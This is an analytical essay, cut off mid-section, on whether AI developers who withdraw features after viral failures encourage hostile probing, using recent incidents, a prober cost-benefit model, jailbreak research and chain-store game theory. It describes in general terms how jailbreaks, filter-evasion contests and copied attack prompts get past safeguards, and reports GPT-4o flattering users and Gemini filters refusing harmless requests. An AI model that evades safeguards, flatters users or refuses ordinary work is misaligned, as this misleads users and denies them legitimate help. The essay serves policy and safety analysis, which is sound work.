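# Does pulling AI features after public failures invite more hostile probing?

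## The question and the possible responses to a public failure

AI companies often release a new feature to the whole public at once, and sometimes withdraw it within days because examples of its bad output have spread. On 30 July 2026, Horowitz's *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (2026) announced an image generator inside Google's free satellite map of the world and invited users to "type whatever you want to see". Google withdrew the tool the next day, with fake images of bomb craters and a flood at the US Capitol already circulating, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

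Pulling a feature after a viral failure, meaning a bad output or behaviour that spreads widely online or in the press, may invite further attacks. If people can predict that a developer will respond this way, those who would enjoy the feature's removal, profit from it or sincerely want it have more reason to look for such a failure, and more people will look. For this to happen, some people must want the withdrawal itself, as well as the attention that a funny or alarming screenshot brings anyway. They must base their expectations on what the developer did before, and those expectations must lead them to probe the product more than they otherwise would.

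Google's explanation gave such people some useful information. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) reprinted the company's statement that it had seen "people sharing screenshots of generated imagery that appear to violate our policies" and was rolling back the feature while it worked on "stronger guardrails". Google did not say which policies, or what the guardrails would block. An onlooker could learn from this that shared screenshots had led to a withdrawal, but very little about how bad a screenshot has to be to cause one.

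One can just as easily argue that withdrawing a feature reduces hostile probing, because nobody can probe a feature that no longer exists. Withdrawal also limits harm. Jake Godin, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told NPR that fake satellite pictures would proliferate if people could make them with a single click, so each extra day online would add to the harm. Withdrawal also leaves reporters with no new examples and gives critics who wanted a fix more than they asked for. On this view, a developer invites trouble by leaving a broken feature running, because anybody can test it and every new failure confirms the last. *AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot* (Olson, 2025) described companies that were going further and giving up chatbots altogether because they feared liability and loss of control.

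The Google Earth case supports this rival claim only in part. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) quoted OSINTtechnical, an X account with nearly two million followers, on the "immediate, catastrophic damage to the credibility of satellite imagery", which removing the tool could not reverse. Google Earth images and Google's AI also remained available separately. NPR described a fake picture of a damaged US base in Bahrain that somebody appeared to have made from the two, and that circulated before the one-click tool existed. Fortune (2026) was still covering the story a week after the removal. Still, a week of articles about a withdrawn feature is probably better for a company than leaving the feature up and facing a month of new fakes.

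Both predictions can be true because they concern different targets. Withdrawing a feature ends the probing of that feature, but the effect on probing of the developer's other products, of competitors' products, and of the same feature if it returns is much less obvious. A company of Google's size always has another product, and Google said it was working on guardrails for the withdrawn feature, which implies a second launch. The disagreement is therefore about whether the extra interest in later targets outweighs the probing that the withdrawal prevented.

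### What a developer can do

*Retreat* means withdrawing a feature or model in response to a failure. It can be permanent or a pause for repairs, which is how Google presented its retreat on Google Earth. Replacing a faulty new version of a model with an older one also counts.

*Narrowing* leaves the feature running with new limits on topics, users or length of use. ARY News' *Google blocks Disney-related prompts on Gemini and Nano Banana tools* (2026) reports that Google's image tools stayed up but began to reject prompts for characters resembling Disney's. Disney's lawyers had sent a cease-and-desist letter two months earlier, so the case illustrates narrowing but is not evidence about viral failures.

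A developer *holds firm* if it keeps the feature available in substance while fixing faults or defending the product. Google did this with the Google Earth tool for less than a day. According to NPR, the company told critics on 30 July that every image carried SynthID, a watermark that other Google products can detect, and that it blocked image creation "on harmful topics". The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) disputed both defences, reporting that researchers had quickly disproved Google's assurance about checking images for the watermark and had, within hours, generated images of fake nuclear plants, mass protests and waves of refugees. Google then retreated. The order may matter to people watching, because an immediate withdrawal can look like agreement with critics, whereas abandoning a defence overnight looks like giving way to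 pressure, which probers can apply again.

A *precommitted response policy* is a rule, published before any failure, that states how a developer will respond to each kind of failure. For example, a developer might announce that it will shut a feature down if it leaks private data, block requests about disasters within two days if the feature produces realistic fakes of them, and change nothing in response to rude jokes. The developer thus chooses among retreat, narrowing and holding firm before it faces public pressure. A prober could then check in advance whether a particular failure would get the feature shut down.

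Some responses are hard to classify. In the autumn of 2025 Google's Gemma, a language model meant for developers, produced a false claim about Senator Marsha Blackburn, and she accused Google of defamation. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) explained that Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but left it available to developers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. This was narrowing, since developers could still use the model. But Engadget's headline was *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*, and most onlookers would have taken the change for a retreat. The public impression probably affects what probers come to expect more than the technical detail does.

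### What sets a withdrawal off

News reports tend to group all quick withdrawals together. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, discussed the Google Earth tool alongside Meta's Instagram image feature, which Meta launched on 7 July 2026 and dropped within days over privacy (*Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*, The Straits Times, 2026). Lacsina, in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*, grouped factual errors in Google's search features, feedback from ChatGPT's users and the work of safety researchers into a single industry pattern. This grouping is reasonable for studying how hastily companies ship, but it is a poor basis for judging whether retreat encourages attacks, because many of these cases involved no attack.

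Hostile probing is prompting a public AI product to make it fail and to show or exploit the failure. In a clear example that McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, someone persuaded Gap's shopping chatbot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, subjects it was supposed to avoid. Sierra, the startup that supplied the software, apologised to Gap and blamed a "bad actor".

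Other failures turn up in ordinary use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users found that it praised nearly everything they told it. They posted screenshots, and OpenAI went back to a version from the previous November, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fortune (2025) pointed to an underlying tension, that people want a chatbot to be both accurate and friendly. There was also a little deliberate testing. In one widely shared exchange, a user told ChatGPT a made-up story about diverting a runaway trolley into three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and ChatGPT approved.

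A third kind of withdrawal follows an objection to the design. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI removed a ChatGPT option that let users make their conversations visible to search engines. The Irish Times' *'My jaw hit the floor'* (2025) reported that private and commercially sensitive material had become publicly accessible, and that some users had not realised this could happen. The software worked as designed, nobody had tricked a model, and a more capable model would not have helped. Meta's Instagram feature also belongs here, since its critics objected to strangers using their public photos at all.

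Only hostile probing bears directly on the claim, because only probers decide whether to look for failures. Someone who comes across a fault while asking for a recipe is not responding to an incentive, and neither is someone who reads a launch announcement and dislikes the idea. Withdrawals prompted by these other reactions can still matter indirectly, since a prober may see OpenAI reverse an update that made its chatbot fawn over users and conclude that any bad publicity gets the company to act. But counting these withdrawals as successful probing would overstate the evidence.

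Sometimes the trigger is hard to establish even for a single case. Engadget reported that the Gemma affair began when someone asked whether Blackburn had ever "been accused of rape", and the model reportedly answered yes and listed fake news articles in support. A political opponent looking for a scandal might type that question, but so might someone checking a rumour, and the wording alone doesn't show which it was. With Google Earth, all the triggers were present within hours. Experts objected to the idea of a forgery tool inside a reference map, other people made fakes to show how easy it was, and some were only playing. The Axios reporter generated missile sites in Iran and a cratered American air base, and other users added whales offshore.

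### Probing, testing and safeguards

Good-faith testing means looking for failures to get them fixed, usually by reporting them to the developer. It differs from hostile probing in its purpose, though a person can have both purposes at once. Companies do some of this testing themselves before a launch, which they call red teaming. One Washington Post investigator wondered publicly whether Google had red-teamed the Google Earth tool at all.

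Henk van Ess, the open-source researcher who first wrote about the tool's dangers, asked it for refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bombed hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR. This was hostile probing, because he wanted the product to fail publicly. He was also warning of a danger he thought Google should deal with, which is the aim of good-faith testing. The Federation of American Scientists' author did much the same by placing a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and asking readers to tell them apart. "Hostile" therefore describes what the prompt is meant to do to the product, not the person writing it. In this case, the probers were arguably more careful about harm to the public than the developer had been.

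The overlap also complicates the claim, because a count of probes does not distinguish people like van Ess from people who want to use the fakes. If a retreat draws in more of the first group, the developer suffers more embarrassment but the public may be better off. An equal increase in the second group would only do harm.

None of van Ess's requests needed a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, such as wrapping a forbidden request in a story or splitting it into pieces that each look innocent. Olson says jailbreaks let users get a chatbot to go off topic despite its guardrails, sometimes in harmful directions. The effort required matters because anyone with a browser can produce a failure that takes one sentence, while few people can produce one that takes a week of expert work.

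One common safeguard is a *safety classifier*, a separate AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or outputs. It can check requests before they reach the main model and the model's answers before they reach the user. A developer can make the classifier stricter without rebuilding the model, so it is well suited to narrowing.

Stricter filters can also block ordinary users' harmless requests. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collected complaints that Google's Gemini app had begun to block harmless fiction after an August 2026 update. The app also flagged a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a "security risk". A tester on Google's developer forum argued that the same filters still let explicit images through. These are individual accounts with no measured error rate, but they describe both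 ways a filter can fail, by blocking harmless requests and by allowing harmful ones. A developer that restricts a feature in a hurry may annoy its customers without closing the route that probers use.

### What would count as evidence

The claim is right if withdrawing a feature leads to more hostile probing than would have occurred otherwise. It could also be right if the amount of probing stayed the same but more probers chose failures that they expected to force a withdrawal. That shift might be easier to see than an increase in probing. Probers might write that they want a feature withdrawn and cite an earlier withdrawal as their reason for expecting success, or they might copy the kind of failure that led to the last withdrawal even when easier ones were available.

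A rise in reported failures after a developer pulls a feature would not be enough to show that pulling it invited more hostile probing. Developers are likely to pull features after the worst failures, which attract more probing whatever the developer does next. It would be better to compare each case with a similar failure in a similar product where the developer narrowed the feature or left it unchanged. Such pairs are rare and differ from one another.

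Reported failures are also a weak measure of probing. Ten screenshots of failures might come from a hundred attempts to break a weak product or ten thousand attempts to break a robust one, and usually only the developer could tell which, from its own logs. Public records obscure the motives for probing too. *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, has an AI-generated summary that classes the whole episode as misuse and does not separate researchers' demonstrations from attempts to deceive. A rise in such entries might mean more attackers, more testers or just more journalists watching.

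The rival claim, that pulling a feature reduces hostile probing, has to meet the same standard. People necessarily stopped prompting the Google Earth tool once it was gone, so that alone doesn't support the rival claim. The developer's products as a whole, including the relaunched feature, would have to draw less hostile probing after a retreat than they would have if the developer had kept the feature running.

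## What a hostile prober gains and pays

Whether a habit of retreat draws in hostile probers depends on what those people want and how hard they must work to get it. Someone who sits down to break a chatbot or an image generator is making a small gamble. The attempt takes time, it often comes to nothing, and the reward arrives only if the product does something bad enough to post. In a simple model of the decision, the person goes ahead when

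s(g + r·v) > c

Here s is the chance of finding a failure worth posting. The private gain, g, is what the prober gets from the failure itself, such as a laugh, status in an online group or a story to publish. The developer then retreats with probability r, and v is what that retreat is worth to the prober. The downside, c, is the prober's effort plus any penalty they expect. Both s and r are the prober's estimates, so a developer that almost never retreats could still attract people who expect it to retreat.

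A developer's habit of withdrawing features affects a prober's decision only through r, and the effect of r is proportional to v. If the prober gains nothing from seeing the feature withdrawn, the developer's past behaviour has no effect on the decision.

### A hobbyist and a campaigner

Suppose that one session in five turns up something worth posting, so s = 0.2, and that a session costs c = 1. A session is then worthwhile if the prize is at least c/s = 1/0.2 = 5.

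A hobbyist who breaks chatbots for fun values a failure at g = 8 and doesn't care what happens to the feature, so v = 0. Since 8 is more than 5, the hobbyist probes whatever the developer does. A campaigner who thinks the feature should not exist values a failure at only g = 1 but a withdrawal at v = 10. The campaigner's expected prize is 1 + 10r, which exceeds 5 only if r is above 0.4. Only the hobbyist would probe a developer that withdrew features after three in ten public failures, but both would probe one that did so after five in ten.

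Now suppose better safeguards halve s to 0.1, so the prize must exceed 10. The hobbyist, whose prize is only 8, stops. The campaigner carries on only if r is above 0.9, meaning a retreat is almost certain. Better safeguards can therefore deter both people, while refusing to retreat can deter only the campaigner.

Real probers often have mixed motives, and some would be sorry to lose the feature. The table adds two such people, again with invented numbers and c = 1.

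| Prober | g | v | Probes at s = 0.2 | Probes at s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 8 | 0 | always | never |
| Campaigner | 1 | 10 | if r is above 0.4 | if r is above 0.9 |
| Journalist | 8 | 3 | always | if r is above 0.67 |
| Fan of the feature | 8 | −4 | if r is below 0.75 | never |

A journalist who breaks an AI feature gets one story from the failure and a second, smaller one if the developer withdraws the feature. While the feature is easy to break, the first story alone justifies the effort. Once it is harder to break, the journalist also needs a good chance of the second. So hardening a feature reduces probing overall, but it can also make some people who would have probed regardless consider how often the developer withdraws features after failures.

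The fan enjoys breaking the feature but wants to keep using it. A developer that nearly always pulls features after public failures deters the fan from probing, or at least gives them a reason to keep their screenshots private. This effect supports the rival claim that pulling features reduces probing.

Leaving fans aside, r matters only to people whose private gain g is below c/s but whose g + v is above it. People with a g above c/s probe anyway, and people with a g + v below c/s stay away even if retreat is certain. How many people fall in between is an empirical question.

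A developer's choices about when to withdraw a feature can also change which failures people look for. Suppose a session spent seeking a rude joke produces one half the time, and one in ten of those jokes leads to a withdrawal. A session spent seeking a convincing fake of a disaster succeeds a fifth of the time, and six in ten of those fakes lead to a withdrawal. For a campaigner who values a failure at 1 and a withdrawal at a further 10, a session spent on jokes is worth 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1, and a session spent on disasters is worth 0.2 × (1 + 6) = 1.4. The hobbyist, who values either failure at 8, gets 4 from jokes and only 1.6 from disasters. A developer that retreats only after grave failures would therefore steer campaigners towards them. That may be worse for the public than a few rude jokes, although grave failures are also the most important ones to find.

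### What people who attack models want

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attack language models about why they do it. The interviews took place by video in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The group included Microsoft and Google employees, academics, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Interviewers also asked people to share their screens and demonstrate an attack, to give them concrete examples to discuss. Three researchers then labelled more than 2,000 passages and grouped the labels into themes.

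Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity, for fun or because they worried about the harm the technology might do. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Many mentioned getting credit from other people online, and one recalled a tweet that about 100,000 people had seen. Some did it for a living, and another hoped to be hired to do it. Nearly all of these motives belong in g.

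Two remarks came closer to the campaigner's position. One interviewee wanted the public to see that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not have the technology under control. Another argued that developers should not build some applications at all, because attackers could hijack them, and that somebody had to tell them so. Someone with the second view would presumably welcome seeing such an application withdrawn, which would make v positive. Neither remark amounts to a plan to get a particular feature pulled.

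The study cannot show how common such views are. Inie and colleagues aimed to map the range of motives and mostly avoided counting them, and they recruited people who shared their methods openly. They also acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to admit breaking the law. At the time, the interviewees had seen only a few withdrawals, such as Microsoft's removal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, so their low interest in forcing one does not rule out more interest now.

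Still, Inie and colleagues observed that people published failures within hours of each large company's release of a new model, before the developer had responded to anything. Much of this early probing would probably have happened under any response policy, because a new model is interesting and nobody has posted the obvious jokes yet.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a broader survey, supports this. It covered roughly 900 chatbot users, about a quarter of whom had jailbroken a chatbot. Three motives were about equally common: 129 people wanted to explore what the chatbot could do, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information that it had refused to give them. Most of the jailbreakers had only one of these motives. People who want information have no reason to post anything, and they lose out if the developer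 withdraws the model or fixes the flaw. They add to the number of jailbreaks but not to the number of viral failures, which is another reason to distinguish the two.

Online communities increase the rewards of probing by giving probers an audience, and reduce the effort by letting newcomers copy what others have found. *Dark LLMs* (2025) reported that one forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks had about 141,000 members, though joining a forum takes one click and many members may never attack anything. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) described JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where people uploaded prompts and other users voted on whether they worked. The most popular prompts went to the top of the page, so contributors could gain status and beginners could use those prompts instead of finding their own.

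However, copied attacks usually fail. *PrompTrend* (2025) traced 42.9% of first-seen jailbreaks to Discord, a group-chat platform, and found that attacks from there succeeded 2.8% of the time, against 2.1% for those from the forum site Reddit and 1.3% for those from the code-sharing site GitHub. With s = 0.028, the hobbyist who values an AI failure at 8 expects to gain about 0.22 from each attempt. An attempt isn't worth making if the effort is valued at 1, but it is if copying and pasting lowers that to 0.1. People can therefore have reason to probe often even when few attempts succeed.

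People also start probing because they have seen others succeed. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of researchers who test language models, found that a common reason for starting the work was seeing users get past safeguards and share the conversations. Others became interested through competitions. A viral failure can therefore attract new probers whether or not the developer pulls the feature.

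### When difficulty is part of the fun

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024 to a contest on the internet forum 4chan. Users there had competed daily for weeks to get past the filters on popular image generators, including Microsoft Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024). CBS News reported that Graphika saw this as a "game" in which players tried to make lewd and sometimes violent pictures of famous women. The images moved from 4chan to Telegram and then to X, where one stayed up for 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views.

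The players wanted the picture, and withdrawing the generators would have ended the game, so v was probably zero or negative for most of them. In The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (2024), Graphika described a community that enjoyed the challenge of beating safeguards and saw new restrictions as one more obstacle. For such people, g rises with difficulty. If a new filter halves s to 0.1 but raises g from 8 to 12, the expected gain is 1.2, which exceeds the cost of 1, so the player continues. The same filter stopped the hobbyist in the earlier example because g stayed at 8.

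Graphika seems to have inferred these motives from what people posted, so its account is less direct than an interview. But anonymous posters on 4chan have less reason to present themselves well than people talking to researchers do. Together, the two sources suggest that hobbyists are common and include both pleasant and nasty people.

Some probers want to expose the people behind a system. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses social media users who provoke suspected bot accounts into revealing that they are automated. The prober gains from that proof, and v would be the value of having the platform remove the account. One of the paper's examples is a widely shared screenshot that nobody has verified. Anyone who fakes a screenshot can skip the search, which pushes s close to 1 and reduces the effort to a few minutes of editing. A developer that withdrew features before checking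 the evidence would reward fakers as well as probers.

### Journalists, politicians, rivals and security researchers

Journalists have a high g because a failure gives them a story, and their employers pay for the time they spend on it. A withdrawal gives them a follow-up and some proof that the first story mattered, so v is positive even for a reporter with no opinion about the feature. But the failure alone is enough for most of these stories. A reporter who tests a new image tool on launch day, as one from Axios did with Google Earth, would probably write the article whether or not a withdrawal seemed likely.

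For a politician, v may be larger than g, because accusing a technology company brings some attention and making it back down brings more. Probing also takes little effort, since a staff member or supporter can do the typing. Unlike the other groups, politicians can raise r themselves by threatening hearings or new laws. When Senator Blackburn complained about Gemma, Google had reasons to respond that it would not have had if an anonymous user had posted the same output. The same is true to a lesser degree of an X account with two million followers. The best-placed probers can therefore expect a developer to retreat more often than it does on average.

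Rival companies have less reason to probe than they seem to, because they would share the gains from a withdrawal. Suppose a withdrawal would send custom worth 20 to a developer's five equal competitors, so that each gets 4. With g = 0 and s = 0.2, even a certain retreat (r = 1) brings each rival an expected 0.8, which is less than the cost of 1. Each rival would prefer that someone else did the probing. A company caught probing would also face embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, and its own products would be easy to target in revenge. Rivalry matters more in a market with two companies, where the only competitor collects the full 20 and probing is worthwhile once r exceeds 0.25.

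Outsiders can't easily tell whether a prober is hostile. CybersecAsia reported that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that preceded the temporary shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but finding flaws in other companies' software is also a normal part of security research.

Security researchers usually have a high g, made up of publications, reputation and job offers. It is harder to tell whether their v is positive or negative. Some would count a withdrawal as proof that their finding mattered, while others would prefer a repair because they need the product online to keep studying it. Their g also depends on whether they publish or report privately, which is why some developers pay bounties for reports. A quick repair without a withdrawal fully satisfies a good-faith tester.

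Of all these groups, campaigners, politicians and, in concentrated markets, rivals are the most likely to respond to r. There are fewer of them than hobbyists, but they may matter disproportionately because they look for the failures that cause withdrawals and often have the audience to publicize them.

### Penalties and refusals

A developer can also act on c and s, and research on crime and war offers some guidance about which to choose. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker modeled a potential offender as weighing a gain b against a penalty f that arrives with probability p. A risk-neutral person offends when b > p·f. Only the product p·f matters to them, so a 1% chance of losing 100 deters as much as a 50% chance of losing 2. This makes rare but heavy penalties tempting, since catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker added that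 for people who enjoy risk, the chance of punishment matters more than its size.

The evidence suggests that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, based its *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) on a 2013 review by Daniel Nagin, a criminologist who has reviewed this research several times since the 1990s. It concluded that the certainty of being caught is a "vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Tyler, writing for the research firm NSI (2024), likewise ranks certainty first, the speed of punishment second and its severity last. Tyler also stresses that people respond to the risks they perceive, and that these perceptions often, though not always, affect how frequently they break rules.

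A ban on a user's account does poorly by these standards. The developer may not notice the attack until the screenshot spreads, after the prober has collected g. The penalty also can't exceed the effort of replacing the account. Suppose a session takes 0.9 in effort and opening a new account takes 0.1. Even if a ban follows every attack, c rises only from 0.9 to 1, the figure in the worked example, and the hobbyist still probes. Threatening a lifetime ban changes nothing, because the user can abandon the banned account.

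The same ban can be severe for someone who uses their real name and a paid account. If a security consultant would lose 4 from a ban and expects an even chance of getting one, the expected penalty is 2 and c rises to 2.9. At s = 0.2, the consultant would need a prize of 14.5 to go ahead. Bans may drive away the careful testers and leave the anonymous ones, which is one reason testers ask for legal protection. A developer that verified every user's identity would change this calculation, but would also make its product less convenient and less private for everybody else.

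Criminologists think the certainty of being caught deters crime partly because of informal consequences, such as other people's disapproval. This applies less well to hostile probers, many of whom put their names on their work and are applauded for it. Identifying them would add little to c and might even add to g.

A distinction from military strategy fits this problem better. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote that a country can deter an invasion by punishment, which means threatening to retaliate, or by denial, which means keeping forces strong enough that the invasion would probably fail. For an AI developer, bans and lawsuits are punishment and raise c, while safety classifiers and better-trained refusals are denial and lower s. Denial has the certainty and speed that bans lack, because a refusal arrives at once and, when the safeguard works,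 every time, even for a user the developer cannot identify.

Keeping a feature after a public failure is also a form of denial, but only against people who want it withdrawn. The campaigner gets the screenshot but doesn't get the feature removed. In the worked example, reducing r from 0.5 to 0.3 stops the campaigner, as halving s does, and requires no engineering work. However, it does not deter the hobbyist, and the public remains exposed to the fault until the developer repairs it.

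Developers have begun to combine account records with denial. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, would treat accounts it assessed as higher risk more conservatively, and said in its safety overview that it had trained the model to adjust for such users. This lowers s for a known offender without a ban, and the offender may not notice. But a new account has no record, so the measure is probably weakest against casual, anonymous probers.

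### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The most systematic figures on effort come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI systems. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests to the same model. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later one took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The testers expected a novice to need far longer.

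For comparison, most of the amateurs whom Inie and colleagues interviewed three years earlier estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Seven hours of expert work is more than most hobbyists would put in. If c = 1 stands for ten minutes, seven hours is c = 42, and at s = 0.2 the prize would have to exceed 210, which is far more than either the hobbyist or the campaigner stands to gain.

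However, the increase applies to help with biological weapons, one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, also from December 2025, Xander Davies, who leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, said his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. The institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Across the models it compared, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. Resistance depended on how much effort the company had put into its defences, so s is largely the developer's choice.

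Later results concern cyberattacks, where developers have also invested heavily. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies' team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The Decoder identified the model as GPT-5.5 and reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reported that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

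OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed 99% of the time against Sol and 59% of the time against Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one request will often refuse a similar one, and the developer may flag the account in the meantime. Even so, halving or quartering the success rate per request does not reduce s by the same factor for someone who keeps trying.

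Models' resistance to jailbreaks does not always improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's November statement that it had adjusted the two models' refusals for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", and noted that this only partly solved the problem. Attackers' tools are also improving. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation replaces hours of human work with computing power, which may be cheaper.

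One person's seven hours of work can also serve thousands of others. Once someone posts a working jailbreak, anyone can copy it until the developer fixes the flaw. Inie and colleagues' interviewees said that what works one day may fail the next, because companies keep updating their models. The speed of repair therefore matters as much as the strength of the original safeguard. If a developer keeps the feature running, patching within a day leaves copiers very little time, but patching slowly lets everyone use the most skilled attacker's work.

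These figures are also of little use for judging the failures that have led developers to pull features. The testers measure how hard it is to get detailed help with weapons or hacking, whereas van Ess's Google Earth fakes and the false claim about Senator Blackburn each took one plain request.

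## How past retreats shape what the next prober expects

A campaigner who wants a feature withdrawn has to estimate r, the chance that a public failure will make the developer retreat. The developer's past responses are the obvious evidence, but they may not predict the next one, because a company that held firm last year may have had good reasons then and none now. Economists faced the same problem when studying price wars. A firm with branches in many towns might sell at a loss to ruin its first local competitor and scare off the rest, but this works only if the rest expect the same treatment.

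The economist Reinhard Selten modeled the problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) as a game in which an established firm faces a series of challengers, each of whom sees how it treated the earlier ones. As *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes it, a chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and in each town in turn, a local trader decides whether to open a rival shop. If the shop opens, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. The chain earns 5 in a town where nobody challenges it, 2 where it shares and 0 where it fights. A trader earns 2 from sharing, 1 from investing elsewhere and 0 from a price war.

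When the game is applied to AI, the developer is the chain store and the probers are the traders. A prober who produces a public failure is like a trader who opens a shop. The developer can then retreat, which corresponds to sharing the market, or hold firm, which corresponds to starting a price war. Each prober has to attack a different feature, or the same one after a relaunch. Selten warned readers not to take the story for "a model of a real situation", and no AI company faces a fixed list of 20 probers who arrive one at a time. The game still helps show what has to be true for the next prober to learn anything from a past response.

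### Working back from the last prober

Suppose everybody knows that this developer always prefers retreating to holding firm, because retreating ends the bad press and letters from politicians that holding firm would prolong. Suppose also that each prober would gladly probe a developer that retreats, but would rather do nothing than probe one that holds firm.

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the final decision and working towards the first. When the twentieth prober produces a failure, the developer has no later probers to deter, so it takes the less damaging option and retreats. The twentieth prober expects this, so it probes whatever happened to the other 19.

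The twentieth prober is going to probe whatever the developer does about the nineteenth, so holding firm against the nineteenth would not scare off the twentieth. It would only leave the developer worse off, so the developer retreats again. The nineteenth prober can also work this out, and therefore probes.

The eighteenth prober is in the same position, because the last two will probe regardless. In *Reputation and Repeated Games*, Rasmussen (2006) traces this argument back through all 20 markets in the original story and finds that the chain never gains from "building a reputation for ferocity". The chain earns 40 (20 × 2), although it would have earned 100 if everyone had stayed away. Likewise, all 20 probers probe, and the developer gives way each time.

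A developer could try to deter probing by announcing that it will never withdraw a feature in response. If every prober believed the announcement, nobody would probe, and the developer would never face the consequences of keeping its word. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody gains by changing only their own. However, as *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains, equilibria that backward induction rules out often depend on "incredible threats", which the person making them would not want to carry out. The developer's announcement is such a threat, because the developer would withdraw the feature if someone probed anyway.

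### Why Selten called the result a paradox

In this argument, the developer's record has no effect on what anyone expects. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that, oddly, the next challenger would still expect the chain to share the market even if it had fought every previous one, because the argument considers only the towns still to come. The economist Alexander Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, asks students to imagine 1,000 challengers, of whom the first 100 all entered and all met a price war. Challenger 101 has to decide whether to trust a theory that wrongly predicted the chain's response to each of them.

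Selten accepted the logic but did not believe people would act on it. *Isomorphic Strategy Spaces in Game Theory* (2013) quotes his view that only the induction argument is correct as game theory, but that even players who understood it perfectly would expect the chain to fight early challengers and scare off later ones. He thought this conflict "merits the name of a paradox". In *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023) also quote his admission that he would fight if he were running the chain. In his experience, mathematically trained people agreed that the induction was valid but would "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

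Fighting can also earn the chain more than sharing. In Trockel's example, the chain fights the first seven challengers and earns nothing in those towns. If this keeps the next nine away, the chain earns 9 × 5 = 45 in their towns, which already exceeds the 40 it would get by sharing all 20.

Selten himself proposed that people decide at three levels, by routine, by imagining what might happen or by careful reasoning, and that someone who has found the answer by reasoning may still follow routine. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, suggested that players should attach their own probabilities to everyone's later moves and choose accordingly. A prober who did this might well give a developer with a long record of firmness a low chance of retreating. Rosenthal left open where the probabilities come from, and the next two papers supplied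 an answer.

### A small doubt about the developer

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) drops one assumption, that challengers know for certain what the established firm wants. The firm is probably *weak*, meaning that it finds fighting costly, as before, but there is a small chance that it is *strong* and would rather fight than give way. An AI developer might be strong because its chief executive hates backing down, or because a withdrawal would break contracts with large customers. Probers have to guess which kind they face, since only the developer knows.

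Its *reputation*, p, is the probability that observers give to its being strong. The payoffs from each encounter are as follows.

| What happens | Prober | Weak developer | Strong developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prober stays away | 0 | a | a |
| Prober probes, developer retreats | b | 0 | −1 |
| Prober probes, developer holds firm | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

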